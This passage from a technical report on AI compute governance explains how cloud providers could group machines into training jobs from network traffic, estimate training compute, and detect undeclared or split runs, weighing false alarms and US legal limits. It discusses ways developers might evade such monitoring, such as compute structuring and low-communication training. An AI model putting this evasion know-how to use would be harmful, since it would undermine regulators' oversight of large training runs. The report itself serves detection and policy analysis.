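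The provider therefore has to keep the shared servers in the graph and judge their traffic. A storage server mostly sends training data and occasionally receives a saved copy of the model, while a synchroniser's traffic is steady in both directions. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a synchroniser divided into as many parts as there are groups, with the parts combining their data with one another. A provider that looks for a single server contacted by all the groups could therefore miss the connection, because the path between two groups may run through two machines without accelerators.

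Failures may also reveal such a run. When a group of accelerators rejoins after a long failure, it copies the current state of the model directly from another group. The Google team's simulations assume that each chip fails once a year on average, which means a failure about every 53 minutes in a run on 10,000 chips. Only long failures lead to a direct copy, but over several weeks enough of these copies could occur to connect the groups in the log.

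### When parts of a job rarely communicate

A provider can also wrongly split a run into several jobs by looking at too short a period. LLMPrism needed only one minute of flows because ordinary training jobs communicate at every step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives an example of low-communication training with one exchange about every 33 minutes. If the exchange is brief, a randomly chosen minute has about a 3% chance of including it. Otherwise, the log shows several groups of machines that communicate internally but not with one another.

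Keeping the log for an hour would catch at least one exchange and join the groups. But longer periods create false connections. If a machine works on one job in the morning and another in the afternoon, a graph of the whole day links the two jobs through it. A provider can prevent this by grouping the machines minute by minute, recording when each job starts and ends, and merging two groups only if they exchange data while both are running. It would still have to decide how much traffic counts as a connection. A low threshold would let a few stray packets merge unrelated jobs, while a high one could discard the small, compressed updates that low-communication methods send.

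## Grouping machines when only byte counts are visible

A provider with only byte counts cannot tell which machines communicate with each other, so it cannot group them by looking for connected components. It might still be able to group them by timing if the machines in a job are busy at the same moments.

### Machines in one job share a clock

A job's traffic can be very regular. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) read a university cluster's counters ten times a second. One job on four machines, probably AI training, repeated a 7-second cycle for 12 hours with almost no variation. In each cycle, the network port they plotted ran at its limit of 100 Gbit/s for two seconds. Only seven of the 7,399 jobs in their data used more than one machine, so this example is little evidence of how common such regularity is.

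The machines stay synchronized because they wait for one another. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) explains that they do this many times within one large exchange, which consists of small messages that each depend on earlier ones. *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined exchanges from inside the communication software and found that all members of a ring send and receive consistently when an exchange completes correctly. In the clusters it studied, 82% of slowdowns began with a machine that joined the exchange late because of its own calculations or data loading. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a connection broken for more than four seconds stops the whole job.

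This shared clock defeats the covariance method for finding flows from totals, which needs flows that vary independently. Suppose instead that every flow in a job follows the same pattern over time, q(t), and differs only in size:

xᵢⱼ(t) = aᵢⱼ × q(t)

Here aᵢⱼ is a fixed number, which is zero if machine i never sends to machine j. Adding up the flows gives the totals at the ports:

sᵢ(t) = Sᵢ × q(t) and rⱼ(t) = Rⱼ × q(t)

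where Sᵢ is the sum of aᵢₖ over all receivers k, and Rⱼ is the sum of aₖⱼ over all senders k. The covariance is then

Cov(sᵢ, rⱼ) = Sᵢ × Rⱼ × Var(q)

The size of the flow from i to j, aᵢⱼ, does not appear in the formula. Two machines that exchange nothing have the same covariance as two that exchange a lot, as long as their totals are the same. In a ring of four machines where machine 1 sends only to machine 2, machine 1's sent total still varies in step with machine 3's received total. The formula also has the same form as the gravity model, a product of what one machine sends and what the other receives. Within a job, the covariances therefore give the provider only the gravity model's guess, however long it keeps measuring.

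Real flows also fluctuate a little on their own. If each flow has an independent part eᵢⱼ, the covariance becomes

Cov(sᵢ, rⱼ) = Sᵢ × Rⱼ × Var(q) + Var(eᵢⱼ)

In principle, a provider could estimate the first term, subtract it, and look for links in what remains. But if a flow's own fluctuations are a hundredth as large as its share of the common pattern, their variance is a ten-thousandth as large. Much of what looks like noise is also shared, because a delay on one machine delays the others.

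The same calculation is more encouraging for machines in different jobs. If machine i follows pattern q₁ and machine j follows q₂, then

Cov(sᵢ, rⱼ) = Sᵢ × Rⱼ × Cov(q₁, q₂)

This is zero if the two patterns are unrelated. Timing can therefore reveal which machines form a group, but not which of them are linked inside it. The group matters more for finding undeclared runs.

### Four machines on two clocks

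The correlation of two series is their covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it does not depend on how much each machine sends. It is 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Suppose a provider reads four machines' byte counts once a second for 20 seconds, and the machines send and receive in short bursts:

| Machines | Seconds with a burst | Size of each burst | Total in 20 seconds |
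|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 | 200 MB | 1 GB |
| 3 and 4 | 0, 5, 10, 15 | 250 MB | 1 GB |

Machines 1 and 2 have identical series, so their correlation is 1, and the same is true of machines 3 and 4. To compare machines 1 and 3, write 1 for a second with a burst and 0 for a second without one. Machine 1 is busy in 5 of the 20 seconds, machine 3 in 4, and both in just one, second 0. Their covariance is

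1/20 − (5/20 × 4/20) = 0

The correlation between the pairs is therefore exactly 0, so the provider can separate them correctly. The separation would be less clear from the first ten seconds alone, when the correlation between machines 1 and 3 is 0.22.

The window has to be longer when there are more machines, because more pairs can correlate by chance. A thousand machines form 499,500 pairs. For unrelated random series of N readings, chance correlations are typically around 1/√N, and the largest among half a million pairs is about five times that. With an hour of one-second readings, the largest would be about 5/√3,600, or 0.08. Correlations between machines working on the same job should be far above that. Periodic traffic needs more care, because unrelated jobs with similar periods can stay in step for a long time by chance.

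If all four machines burst every four seconds, starting together, every correlation is 1, and the provider cannot tell whether the machines are running one job or two. Customers who train similar models on the same hardware could easily produce this pattern.

If one pair starts a second later, the correlation between the pairs falls to −⅓, but shifting one series by a second before comparing them brings it back to 1. The provider has to allow for such shifts because successive stages of a pipeline are busy at slightly different times. Two unrelated jobs with equal periods could therefore look like two stages of one job.

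Observing traffic for longer may help separate jobs with similar periods. If two jobs have periods of 4.00 and 4.01 seconds, one slips a full cycle behind the other in about 27 minutes. Machines in the same job do not drift apart, because they wait for each other at every exchange. Shared interruptions also help, since a fault that stops one machine soon stops the others in its job but should leave a separate job running.

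But separate jobs are not always independent. Khashab and colleagues trained a model on 16 machines, first alone and then with heavy traffic from other machines on the same network. On standard Ethernet, the average step grew from 735 milliseconds to 1.18 seconds. With Nvidia's traffic management, it stayed at about 667 milliseconds. So on standard Ethernet, one tenant's traffic can change the timing of another's job, which could create correlations between the two. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that operators could schedule jobs so that their bursts alternate, to avoid congestion. This would put a fixed delay between the bursts of unrelated jobs, the same pattern a provider would expect from the stages of a single pipeline.

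### How often the provider has to read the counters

If the provider reads the counters only once every 20 seconds, every reading shows 1 GB sent and 1 GB received for each of the four machines. The provider can no longer tell the pairs apart, and it can't calculate a correlation because the readings never change.

An observer needs more than two readings per cycle of a regular signal's fastest component to recover the signal. *Towards a Cost vs. Quality Sweet Spot for Monitoring Networks* (Yaseen, Arzani and colleagues, 2021) applies this rule, the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, to data-centre monitoring. Two readings per burst cycle may be just about enough to find the period of a burst but not its shape, which depends on faster components.

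Recorded training jobs have a wide range of cycle lengths:

| Job | Length of one cycle | Readings must be closer together than |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 test on 16 machines (Khashab and colleagues) | 0.67 s | 0.33 s |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra test on 64 machines (Khashab and colleagues) | 2.95 s | 1.5 s |
| Probable training job on four machines (Sheinberg and colleagues) | 7 s | 3.5 s |
| Typical job on Alibaba's platform (Liu and colleagues) | 30 s | 15 s |

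Ordinary monitors are often too slow for this. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes Acme, a data centre with two clusters, totalling 4,704 accelerators, used to develop language models. Its network readings are 15 seconds apart, which gives exactly two per cycle for the slowest job in the table and fewer for the others. Konishi and colleagues used readings 60 seconds apart on SAKURAONE. Accelerator monitors run at similar speeds. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) gives an interval of 5 seconds, and *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) gives 10 seconds for Perlmutter, a US supercomputer.

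Slow readings can also be misleading. A byte count is an average over its interval, and averaging a regular wave of period P over an interval L multiplies its height by

|sin(πL/P) / (πL/P)|

For a 7-second cycle and 15-second readings, this is about 0.06. The remaining ripple also appears slower than it is, an effect called aliasing. The readings repeat only every 105 seconds, the shortest time that contains a whole number of both cycles and readings, so a provider would see a faint 105-second rhythm that is not in the traffic.

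All machines in the same job show the false rhythm, so the provider can still use it to link them, but only if it reads every counter at the same moment. If it reads two machines in the same job 3.5 seconds apart, one machine's peaks line up with the other's troughs, and the two seem to be doing opposite things.

Yaseen and colleagues describe a way to detect aliasing by reading the same counter at two different rates, neither a multiple of the other. In the example above, 20-second readings would show a 140-second rhythm, while the 15-second readings show a 105-second one. A real slow rhythm would have the same period in both. They also analysed 1,613 combinations of device and measurement at a large cloud provider, including temperatures and link use. About 11% appeared to have too few readings, though noise or lost data may explain some of these cases. Many others had far more readings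 than they needed, and in a fifth of the examples the operator could have taken a thousandth as many. A provider that wants to read traffic counters more often could partly offset the extra readings by checking temperature sensors less often.

Faster readings are already possible. Khashab and colleagues describe Nvidia switches and network cards that report traffic every 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds. Software on the machines is a cheaper option. Sheinberg and colleagues' tool takes ten readings a second, uses about 0.9% of one processor core, and stores 1.5 GB a day per machine. A provider interested only in byte counts would not need most of that data. But a tenant with full control of the machine could interfere with the tool. Switch counters are safer from tenants, but not from a dishonest operator.

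A provider with minute-by-minute counters can still look for slower events. When a job starts, stops or pauses, all its machines change their traffic at about the same time. The designers of SAKURAONE planned for hourly saves of a 70-billion-parameter model. If the job stopped communicating for a minute or more during each save, the provider would see traffic dip across all its machines. Such signals are less dependable than the rhythm of training steps. Acme's engineers made saving 3.6 to 58.7 times faster by letting training continue during saves, which shortens the dip. Liu and colleagues found that the last members of a large job can take up to ten minutes to start, which makes the shared start harder to detect.

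### Grouping ports by rhythm at Alibaba

Alibaba Cloud already uses byte counts to work out how customers' training jobs are organised. Its SkeletonHunter system looks for network faults on a platform with more than 40,000 accelerators by sending test packets between the ports that a job uses. Testing every pair in a job with 2,048 ports took about 34 minutes, so the engineers wanted to test only the pairs that exchange data. They can measure the throughput of every port once a second, but they cannot see a customer's model or change the communication software inside the customer's containers, the isolated environments in which the job runs.

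For each job, SkeletonHunter starts with these readings, the list of ports in the job, the number of accelerators, and a record of which ports share a machine. It then works in four steps:

1. **Describe each port's rhythm.** A short-time Fourier transform breaks the readings into cycles of different speeds and tracks how strong each one is over time.
2. **Cluster ports with similar rhythms.** Ports that hold the same position in different copies of the model should have similar traffic.
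3. **Apply what the platform knows about jobs.** The clusters should be about equal in size, their average size must divide the number of ports, and no cluster may contain two ports from the same machine.
4. **Order the pipeline stages.** An earlier stage has its bursts before a later one, so the delay between two clusters indicates their order.

For example, a job with 512 accelerators might train eight copies of a model, each spread over 64 accelerators. If each accelerator has its own port, the method should find 64 clusters of eight ports. The cluster size is the number of copies, and dividing 512 by 8 gives the number of accelerators per copy, 64.

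SkeletonHunter then infers which pairs exchange data by fitting the clusters to the usual ways of dividing a model. This is consistent with the common-clock argument because the inference relies on those known layouts as well as timing. If two possible layouts produced the same rhythms, the readings could not show which one a customer had used.

The inferred links were good enough for finding faults. With them, testing 2,048 ports took 25 seconds, less than a typical training step. Over six months, SkeletonHunter found 4,816 network failures. It caught 99.3% of the failures the engineers knew about, and 98.2% of its alarms were correct. It located the faulty component with 95.7% accuracy. Liu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the clusters or the inferred links. The high detection rate suggests SkeletonHunter rarely left out an important link, since it would have missed faults there.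 But the engineers learned about missed failures from customers' complaints, so some may have gone unnoticed. Extra links would only have slowed the tests.

One-second readings were adequate because the jobs were slow, and a 30-second step contains 30 readings. But averaging over each second flattened the bursts. The paper's example shows peaks of about 15 Gbit/s, although the real peaks were close to the port's limit. On a 200 Gbit/s port, a one-second average of 15 Gbit/s could be a 75-millisecond burst at full speed.

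The main difference from a search for undeclared runs is that SkeletonHunter starts with a known set of ports for each job. In LLMPrism, Jiang and colleagues worked out which ports belong to a job from flow records, which a provider with only byte counts does not have. The clustering rule would also give the wrong answer if a provider applied it to a whole data centre, because it puts different stages of one job into different clusters and could put ports from two similar jobs into the same one. A search for whole jobs would have to look for a shared period with stable delays, not for identical traffic. It also could not use the third step, which depends on knowing the size of the job.

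Liu and colleagues warn that the method may fail for customers who are debugging their software or dividing their models in new ways. Their platform could let such customers turn the tests off, but a regulator could hardly do the same.

### Traffic that never reaches a port

Some jobs have a clear traffic rhythm that appears only on the private links inside a machine. Sheinberg and colleagues recorded two jobs that each ran on four accelerators in a single machine. One had bursts about once a minute inside a larger pattern that repeated every 17 minutes, and the other had bursts every 10 and every 60 seconds. An observer at the network port would have seen none of this traffic, however often they checked the counter.

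The same applies to a run that fits into one 72-chip rack, but such a run would be small by the standards of current rules. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes roughly 38,000 H100s, which would fill more than 500 such racks. Newer chips are faster, but not by a factor of 500. A run above the 10²⁶-operation threshold therefore has to use many racks, and in ordinary training these racks exchange data over the network. If a rule set a much lower threshold, some of the runs it covered could fit into one rack, and network traffic would not reveal them.

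Private links also make it hard to trace traffic to an accelerator. Liu and colleagues describe networks in which the first accelerator in every machine connects to one set of switches, the second to another, and so on. If accelerator 1 in machine A has data for accelerator 2 in machine B, the data first moves over a private link to accelerator 2 in machine A, then leaves through that accelerator's port. The counter shows that machine A sent data but not which accelerator produced it, which does little harm when grouping whole machines.

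Ports on the same machine can also carry very different amounts of traffic. In one job that Konishi and colleagues measured, six of a machine's ports peaked at around 18.9 GB/s and the other two at around 8.0 GB/s. A provider that matched ports by volume could have assigned the two groups to different jobs. Matching ports by timing or adding up the traffic on all of a machine's ports avoids this mistake.

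Storage traffic causes the opposite problem, because it reaches the ports and a byte count cannot separate it from the rest. SAKURAONE largely avoids this by giving each machine separate ports for storage. In a cluster without such ports, irregular reads and writes would mix with the regular traffic pattern of training, and two jobs that saved their models at the same time could seem related.

### One total for a whole pod

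Counting bytes at the edge of a pod instead of at each machine hides the differences between machines. If the machines in the example above all sent their bursts out of one pod, its total would contain both the 4-second and the 5-second cycle. A Fourier transform could reveal at least two rhythms, but the total would not show which machines produced which rhythm or how many machines took part.

Konishi and colleagues encountered this problem on SAKURAONE even though a single project had the whole cluster to itself. They wanted to compare the traffic of two large jobs with the totals from the switches in one of the cluster's two pods. Job A ran on 64 machines across both pods, but only one pod had switch data. Job B ran on 32 machines, but another job was using six machines in the same pod. Within a few seconds, traffic between that pod's machines and their switches ranged from 254.5 to 626.9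 GB/s. They concluded that they could not attribute the switch totals to individual jobs.

The figures for job A are also hard to reconcile. Its busiest machine had eight ports at about 22.6 GB/s each, or 181 GB/s in total, but the switches in the first pod recorded only 45.2 GB/s of traffic with all their machines. The busiest machine may have been in the other pod, or the two measurements may have covered different lengths of time. An inspector with only the pod total could not check either explanation.

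The pod's edge did not separate internal from external traffic either. The first layer of switches on SAKURAONE connects to machines and to a second layer, which joins the two pods. Data moving between two first-layer switches in the same pod also has to pass through the second layer, so the links between the layers carry both kinds of traffic. For verification, an operator would have to route everything that leaves a pod through a link that carries nothing else.

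A link like that allows a simple threshold test. Let B be the total traffic rate across the pod's boundary, and b the lowest rate at which a pod could usefully take part in a larger training run. If B stays below b, the pod is not taking part. The test requires no assumptions about traffic rhythms or which machines communicate, and it works with slow counters if b is averaged over the same interval as the counter readings. A run on 38,000 H100s would involve around 300 pods of 128 chips, and each pod would have to exchange data across its boundary.

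If B is above b, the provider learns much less. A total of 20 MB/s could come from one machine or from all 16 machines in a 128-chip pod. The traffic could be from training, a backup, or copying a finished model into the pod. A training job that stays inside the pod adds nothing to the total, so a low reading doesn't show that the pod is idle or that it only runs finished models.

A provider that meters many pods can also compare their totals. As with machines, pods whose totals rise and fall in the same rhythm may belong to the same run, but the method can confuse two runs that have equal periods. It works less well for pods than for machines because several jobs may contribute to each total. The table assumes accurate measurements and ordinary training, in which machines exchange data at every step.

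| View | Which machines form a job | Links inside the job | What else the traffic shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow records | Yes, once the provider has dealt with shared servers | Yes, between machines | How much each pair exchanges, and often how the customer has divided the model |
| Byte counts, more than two readings per cycle | Probably, if the jobs have different rhythms | Only by assuming a usual way of dividing the model | How much each machine sends and receives, and the length of a step |
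| Byte counts, slower readings | Sometimes, from shared starts, stops and long pauses | No | How much each machine sends and receives |
| Totals at a pod boundary | No, although pods with the same rhythm may belong together | No | Whether the pod exchanges enough data to take part in a larger run |
| Internet traffic seen from outside | No | No | How much data the site exchanges with the internet |

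## Ranking large runs and finding the undeclared ones

Once a provider has sorted its machines into jobs, it still has to work out how much computation each job involves and whether anyone has declared it. The provider can get a fair estimate of the computation from traffic, but it can't use traffic to tell whether a run was declared, because declared and undeclared runs exchange the same data.

### How large is a run?

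The provider can work out N, P and t in section one's formula, C = N × P × t × u, from the traffic and its own hardware records, but not the utilisation u. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation between 20% and 60% for language models.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,384 H100s, makes a good test. Suppose a provider had watched that cluster train for 54 days and assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation:

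16,384 × (989 × 10¹²) × (4.67 × 10⁶ seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations

A second method ignores the hardware. Each token costs about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For this model, the second method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. A more detailed calculation that allows for very long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The provider's estimate is 20% to 26% too low. Two more weeks of training, or a utilisation of 50%, would raise it to 3.8 × 10²⁵.

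An error of this size matters only near a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The revoked US executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶. The provider's estimate for the Llama cluster falls to 1.5 × 10²⁵ if it assumes 20% utilisation instead of 40%, and rises to 9.1 × 10²⁵ if it assumes 60% and the faster 8-bit arithmetic. This whole range is above the European threshold and below the American one.

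This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if an estimate assumes 40% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic, the true figure could be anywhere from half the estimate to three times the estimate. A run is almost certainly over a threshold if the estimate is more than twice the threshold, and almost certainly under it if the estimate is less than a third of the threshold. If Meta had used half as many chips for the same 54 days, the estimate would have been 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the provider could not have been sure whether the run was over the European threshold.

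The provider can often judge a run before it ends. At the assumed speed, the Llama cluster passes 10²⁵ operations on day 18. Ranking runs in their first week is harder, because the provider has to guess how long each will last. Erben and colleagues say that training a leading model usually takes two to four months.

Another difficulty is that the law counts operations per model, while the provider sees jobs. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, including training that follows the main run. Some of that later training may take place months afterwards on other machines. The machines used for the main run may also spend some time on work that does not count, such as testing the model.

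### What traffic adds, and what it leaves out

Flow records can also give a rough parameter count. In ordinary data parallelism with many copies of a model, each copy sends about twice its gradient per step, so

parameters ≈ bytes sent by one copy per step / (2 × bytes per value)

If the accelerators holding one copy of the model send a total of 2.68 TB of gradient traffic per step, at two bytes per value, the model has about 670 billion parameters. The provider first has to separate gradient traffic from pipeline traffic. It also has to assume a number format, and if the developer actually uses four bytes per value, the estimate is double the true count.

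Mixture-of-experts models cause a larger error. Their computation depends only on the parameters active for each token, as Erben and colleagues point out, but their gradients cover all the experts. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, putting the parameter count estimated from traffic into the six-operations formula would overstate the compute tenfold.

Even with a correct parameter count, the provider needs the number of tokens to calculate total compute, and the traffic does not reveal it. The provider can calculate the token count by combining the two methods, but any error in the assumed utilisation carries over to the result. For Llama 3.1 405B, 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations would imply 12.4 trillion tokens, while the 3.8 × 10²⁵ figure corresponds to 15.6 trillion.

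The parameter count is more useful for checking a declaration. If a developer declares 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, its machines must have averaged 50% utilisation over the 54 days, which is plausible. If it declares only 10²⁴ operations in total, the implied utilisation is 1.3%, and the provider should ask what the machines were doing the rest of the time. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators compare estimates from several methods in this way. They write that estimates can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest, but that a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of non-compliance.

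Utilisation has to come from another source, such as chip readings or the site's energy use. The content of the training data and the purpose of the model are harder still to infer from traffic. Two models with the same design produce nearly the same traffic even if one trains on medical records and the other on computer code.

### Ranking by expected training compute

A provider that ranked jobs by compute alone would put large inference services at the top. If it ranked them by how much they resemble training, a student's project could come first. Multiplying the two gives a more sensible order:

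score = probability that the job is training × estimated compute

The score is the expected number of training operations. Four invented jobs on H100s, again at 40% utilisation, show how it works:

| Job | Accelerators | Days | Estimated compute | Probability of training | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16,000 | 30 | 1.64 × 10²⁵ | 95% | 1.56 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| B | 24,000 | 60 | 4.92 × 10²⁵ | 10% | 0.49 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
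| C | 4,000 | 40 | 0.55 × 10²⁵ | 99% | 0.54 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| D | 12,000 | 50 | 2.05 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | 2 |

The order would be B, D, A, C if ranked by compute alone, and C, A, D, B if ranked by probability alone. If the provider finds that A is in the register, it removes A from the ranking and starts with D.

This order can change only if the error differs between jobs. For example, if true utilisation is 25% for A and 55% for D, A's score drops to 0.97 × 10²⁵ and D's rises to 1.41 × 10²⁵, which puts D first.

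A regulator enforcing a threshold may prefer to rank jobs by the probability that they are both training and over the threshold. This could put job B ahead of job C, because C is probably below the European threshold even if it is certainly training, while B would be almost five times over it if it is training.

Either score needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about half of the jobs given a 50% probability of being training should turn out to be training. The random-forest classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Rahman and Tajdari, produces such probabilities from chip readings. Rahman and Tajdari note that users can then choose their own alarm threshold. A regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases, while a cloud provider would rather not flag legitimate customers. A provider with only traffic data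 would need to build and calibrate its own classifier, using jobs whose purpose it already knows.

### Putting a divided run back together

All of this assumes that each job is a complete run. A developer may split a run across several jobs for ordinary reasons, such as not having enough free machines at any one site, or to stay below a reporting threshold. The governance literature calls splitting runs to avoid reporting "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank transfers to avoid reports to the authorities.

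Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to link the parts of a split training run. The provider first applies a coarse filter, comparing each job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines with three thresholds. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer has declared it as training. A job that exceeds only one or two is "potentially training". The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal one, because a run above the legal threshold can be split into jobs that each fall below it. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest 10²⁴.

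The provider then goes through each customer's remaining jobs:

1. **Jobs that follow one another.** It adds up their operations, since each could have continued training the model that the previous one left behind.
2. **Jobs that run at the same time.** It adds up those that exchange more than a set amount of data.
3. **Combinations of both.** It adds up groups of jobs that are linked in either way.

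The customer goes on a list for inspection if any sum exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed could train a frontier model within three or four years. For example, three consecutive jobs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations are each below 10²⁶ but total 1.2 × 10²⁶.

The filter is broad enough to catch many customers who have not divided a training run. A large inference service exceeds the threshold for total operations, so it counts as potential training, and its total may be enough to put its owner on the list. A laboratory that completes a hundred unrelated projects of 10²⁴ operations, one after another, also reaches 10²⁶. In practice, the method would produce something close to a list of very large customers. Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather inspect a company needlessly than miss a dangerous run. They expect the burden to be tolerable because few companies can afford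 frontier training.

Traffic could shorten the list. Jobs training the same model side by side have to exchange updates, and flow records would show which jobs do. Consecutive jobs leave weaker evidence, because only the partly trained model has to pass from one to the next. For a 405-billion-parameter model at two bytes per value, that is 810 GB, not counting the optimiser's data. One job would write a file of that size to storage before it ended, and the next would read it when it began. But an inference service also reads a file of that size when it loads the finished model, so the pattern can support a suspicion but not prove it.

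The provider also has to keep its records long enough to cover a whole training run. Seferis and Fist assume that developers typically take about 100 days to train a frontier model, and want it within about 18 months at most. Stretching a run over a longer period does little to hide it if monitoring continues throughout. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates this for a scheme in which inspectors regularly examine a random sample of chips. A run on a tenth of the chips for ten times as long is a tenth as likely to turn up in any one round of sampling, but there are ten times as many rounds. Suppose a run would use 20% of all chips for one round, and the inspectors take enough samples to catch it with 90% probability. Stretching it over 100 rounds reduces that probability only to 87%. In all the cases Shavit considered, the reduction was below 5%.

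When a run is divided among several providers, none of them has the whole record. Seferis and Fist therefore also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each knows who its customers are, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, likewise call for cooperation between providers to limit evasion. Linking the parts of a run would depend mostly on these reports, because no provider can see another's internal traffic. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet service providers could look for suspicious transfers between sites, but says that a competent adversary might get around this.

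Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions and did not test the method on real jobs. They acknowledge that it fails when parts of a run train almost independently and exchange next to nothing. When they wrote, experiments with such low-communication training had reached about a billion parameters, and they doubted that it would work at the frontier. They also expected the remaining exchanges to be easy to recognise because they would come at regular intervals. Both arguments are now weaker. The Google team has since trained models with 5 and 9 billion parameters this way, and newer methods spread the exchanges out or vary the intervals. Frontier models are still far larger, so the doubt about scale remains reasonable.

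### Undeclared does not mean unusual

Anomaly detection is poorly suited to finding undeclared runs because training is normal traffic in an AI cloud. A dozen customers may be legally training large models at any moment. An undeclared run could look like a typical job and go unflagged, while the detector raises an alarm about a broken backup.

What sets the run apart is a missing entry in a register. The provider or regulator has to compare two lists:

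1. For each inferred job, note the customer, the machines, the start and end dates, and a range for the compute.
2. Remove jobs whose highest plausible compute is below the reporting threshold, unless they might be parts of a larger run.
3. Look for a register entry with the same customer, site and period.
4. If there is one, check that the declared compute lies within the inferred range.
5. If there is none, put the job on the list of possible undeclared runs and rank it.

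The procedure covers two kinds of non-compliance that Erben and colleagues distinguish, declaring too little compute (step 4) and declaring nothing (step 5). Step 4 is less precise because utilisation and number format are uncertain, so only a large understatement would stand out.

Matching works only if the register is detailed enough, so the database that Dean and Larsen describe would also need locations and dates. Suppose a customer has declared one run on 10,000 accelerators, and the provider finds two such runs at different sites. Without locations in the register, the provider knows that one run is undeclared but not which. A single entry may also correspond to several jobs, because a run can stop and restart on different machines.

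Some mismatches will have innocent explanations. Under the EU's rules, a developer may still be within its two-week notification period, or may be training a model it will never offer in Europe. Erben and colleagues would like developers to notify when they commit machines to a run, a few days to two weeks before training starts. A job that had been running for a month without an entry would then be much more suspicious than under a rule that lets developers wait.

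### Few undeclared runs, many false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a cloud runs 10,000 jobs in a year, five of which are undeclared training runs, and the whole procedure catches 98% of undeclared runs but also flags 1% of the other jobs. On average, it would flag 4.9 undeclared runs and about 100 other jobs, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real.

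| Jobs tested | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Undeclared runs found | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 4.9 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 4.9 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 4.9 | 33% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 4.9 | 84% |

The last two rows show that testing fewer jobs can help as much as a better detector. Most jobs in a cloud are far too small to reach a legal threshold, and the provider can rule them out by multiplying the number of machines by the running time. If only 100 jobs are large enough, a 1% false-alarm rate is quite good. But searching for divided runs requires a much lower size limit, so the provider tests more jobs and flags more innocent customers.

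Measured error rates are not yet this low. On undisguised workloads, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.90% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. It detects training whether or not the run was declared, so the declared runs still have to be removed using the register. If 2,000 of the 10,000 jobs are declared training runs, the classifier flags about 2,230 jobs. Matching these against a perfect register removes about 1,980 declared runs and leaves about 250 flagged jobs, of which five are undeclared training runs. If the matching fails for 1% of declared runs, it adds another 20 false alarms.

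This classifier uses chip readings, and one based on traffic could do better or worse. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies a detector that uses a site's electricity consumption. The detector's threshold is set at the level exceeded by 1% of simulated power traces without a dominant training run, which fixes its false-alarm rate at 1% in simulation. The rate in a real data centre would differ to the extent that real workloads differ from the simulated ones.

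A false-alarm rate also needs a definition of what counts as one test. If a provider checks every job once a day with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the errors are independent, an innocent job that lasts 30 days has a 26% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Errors on the same job are probably positively correlated, which lowers that chance but means that the same innocent customers are flagged repeatedly.

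Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1% requires about 3,000 innocent jobs in a row without a false alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's collection, which is large for this field, has 537 runs of inference and other non-training work. A provider could gather more from its own customers, but it would need to know what those customers were really doing.

The detector is still useful if the provider responds to a flag by questioning the customer. Investigating 105 suspicious jobs, which include nearly all the undeclared runs, is much easier than investigating 10,000. If the provider instead reports every flagged job to the government automatically, about 100 innocent customers end up in a regulator's files.

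### What US law lets a provider observe

In the United States, the Constitution limits how far the government can use providers to watch their customers. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, concludes that the government can probably require reports of usage figures but not access to encrypted content. Courts have not ruled on such a scheme, so the conclusion is a forecast based on cases about phones, email and online storage.

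The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable government searches generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this principle to the phone numbers a person dials, and lower courts have since applied it to internet addresses and to the "to" and "from" lines of emails. Lu expects courts to apply it to usage logs and the amount of compute a customer buys as well.

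Flow records fit this line of cases well because they list addresses, times and sizes but no content, and byte counts contain even less. Very detailed logs may not fit as well. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court protected mobile phone location records even though phone companies held them, partly because such records reveal so much about a person's life. A long flow log can reveal how a company has divided its model, which the company may regard as a trade secret, so a court might treat the log as more than billing data.

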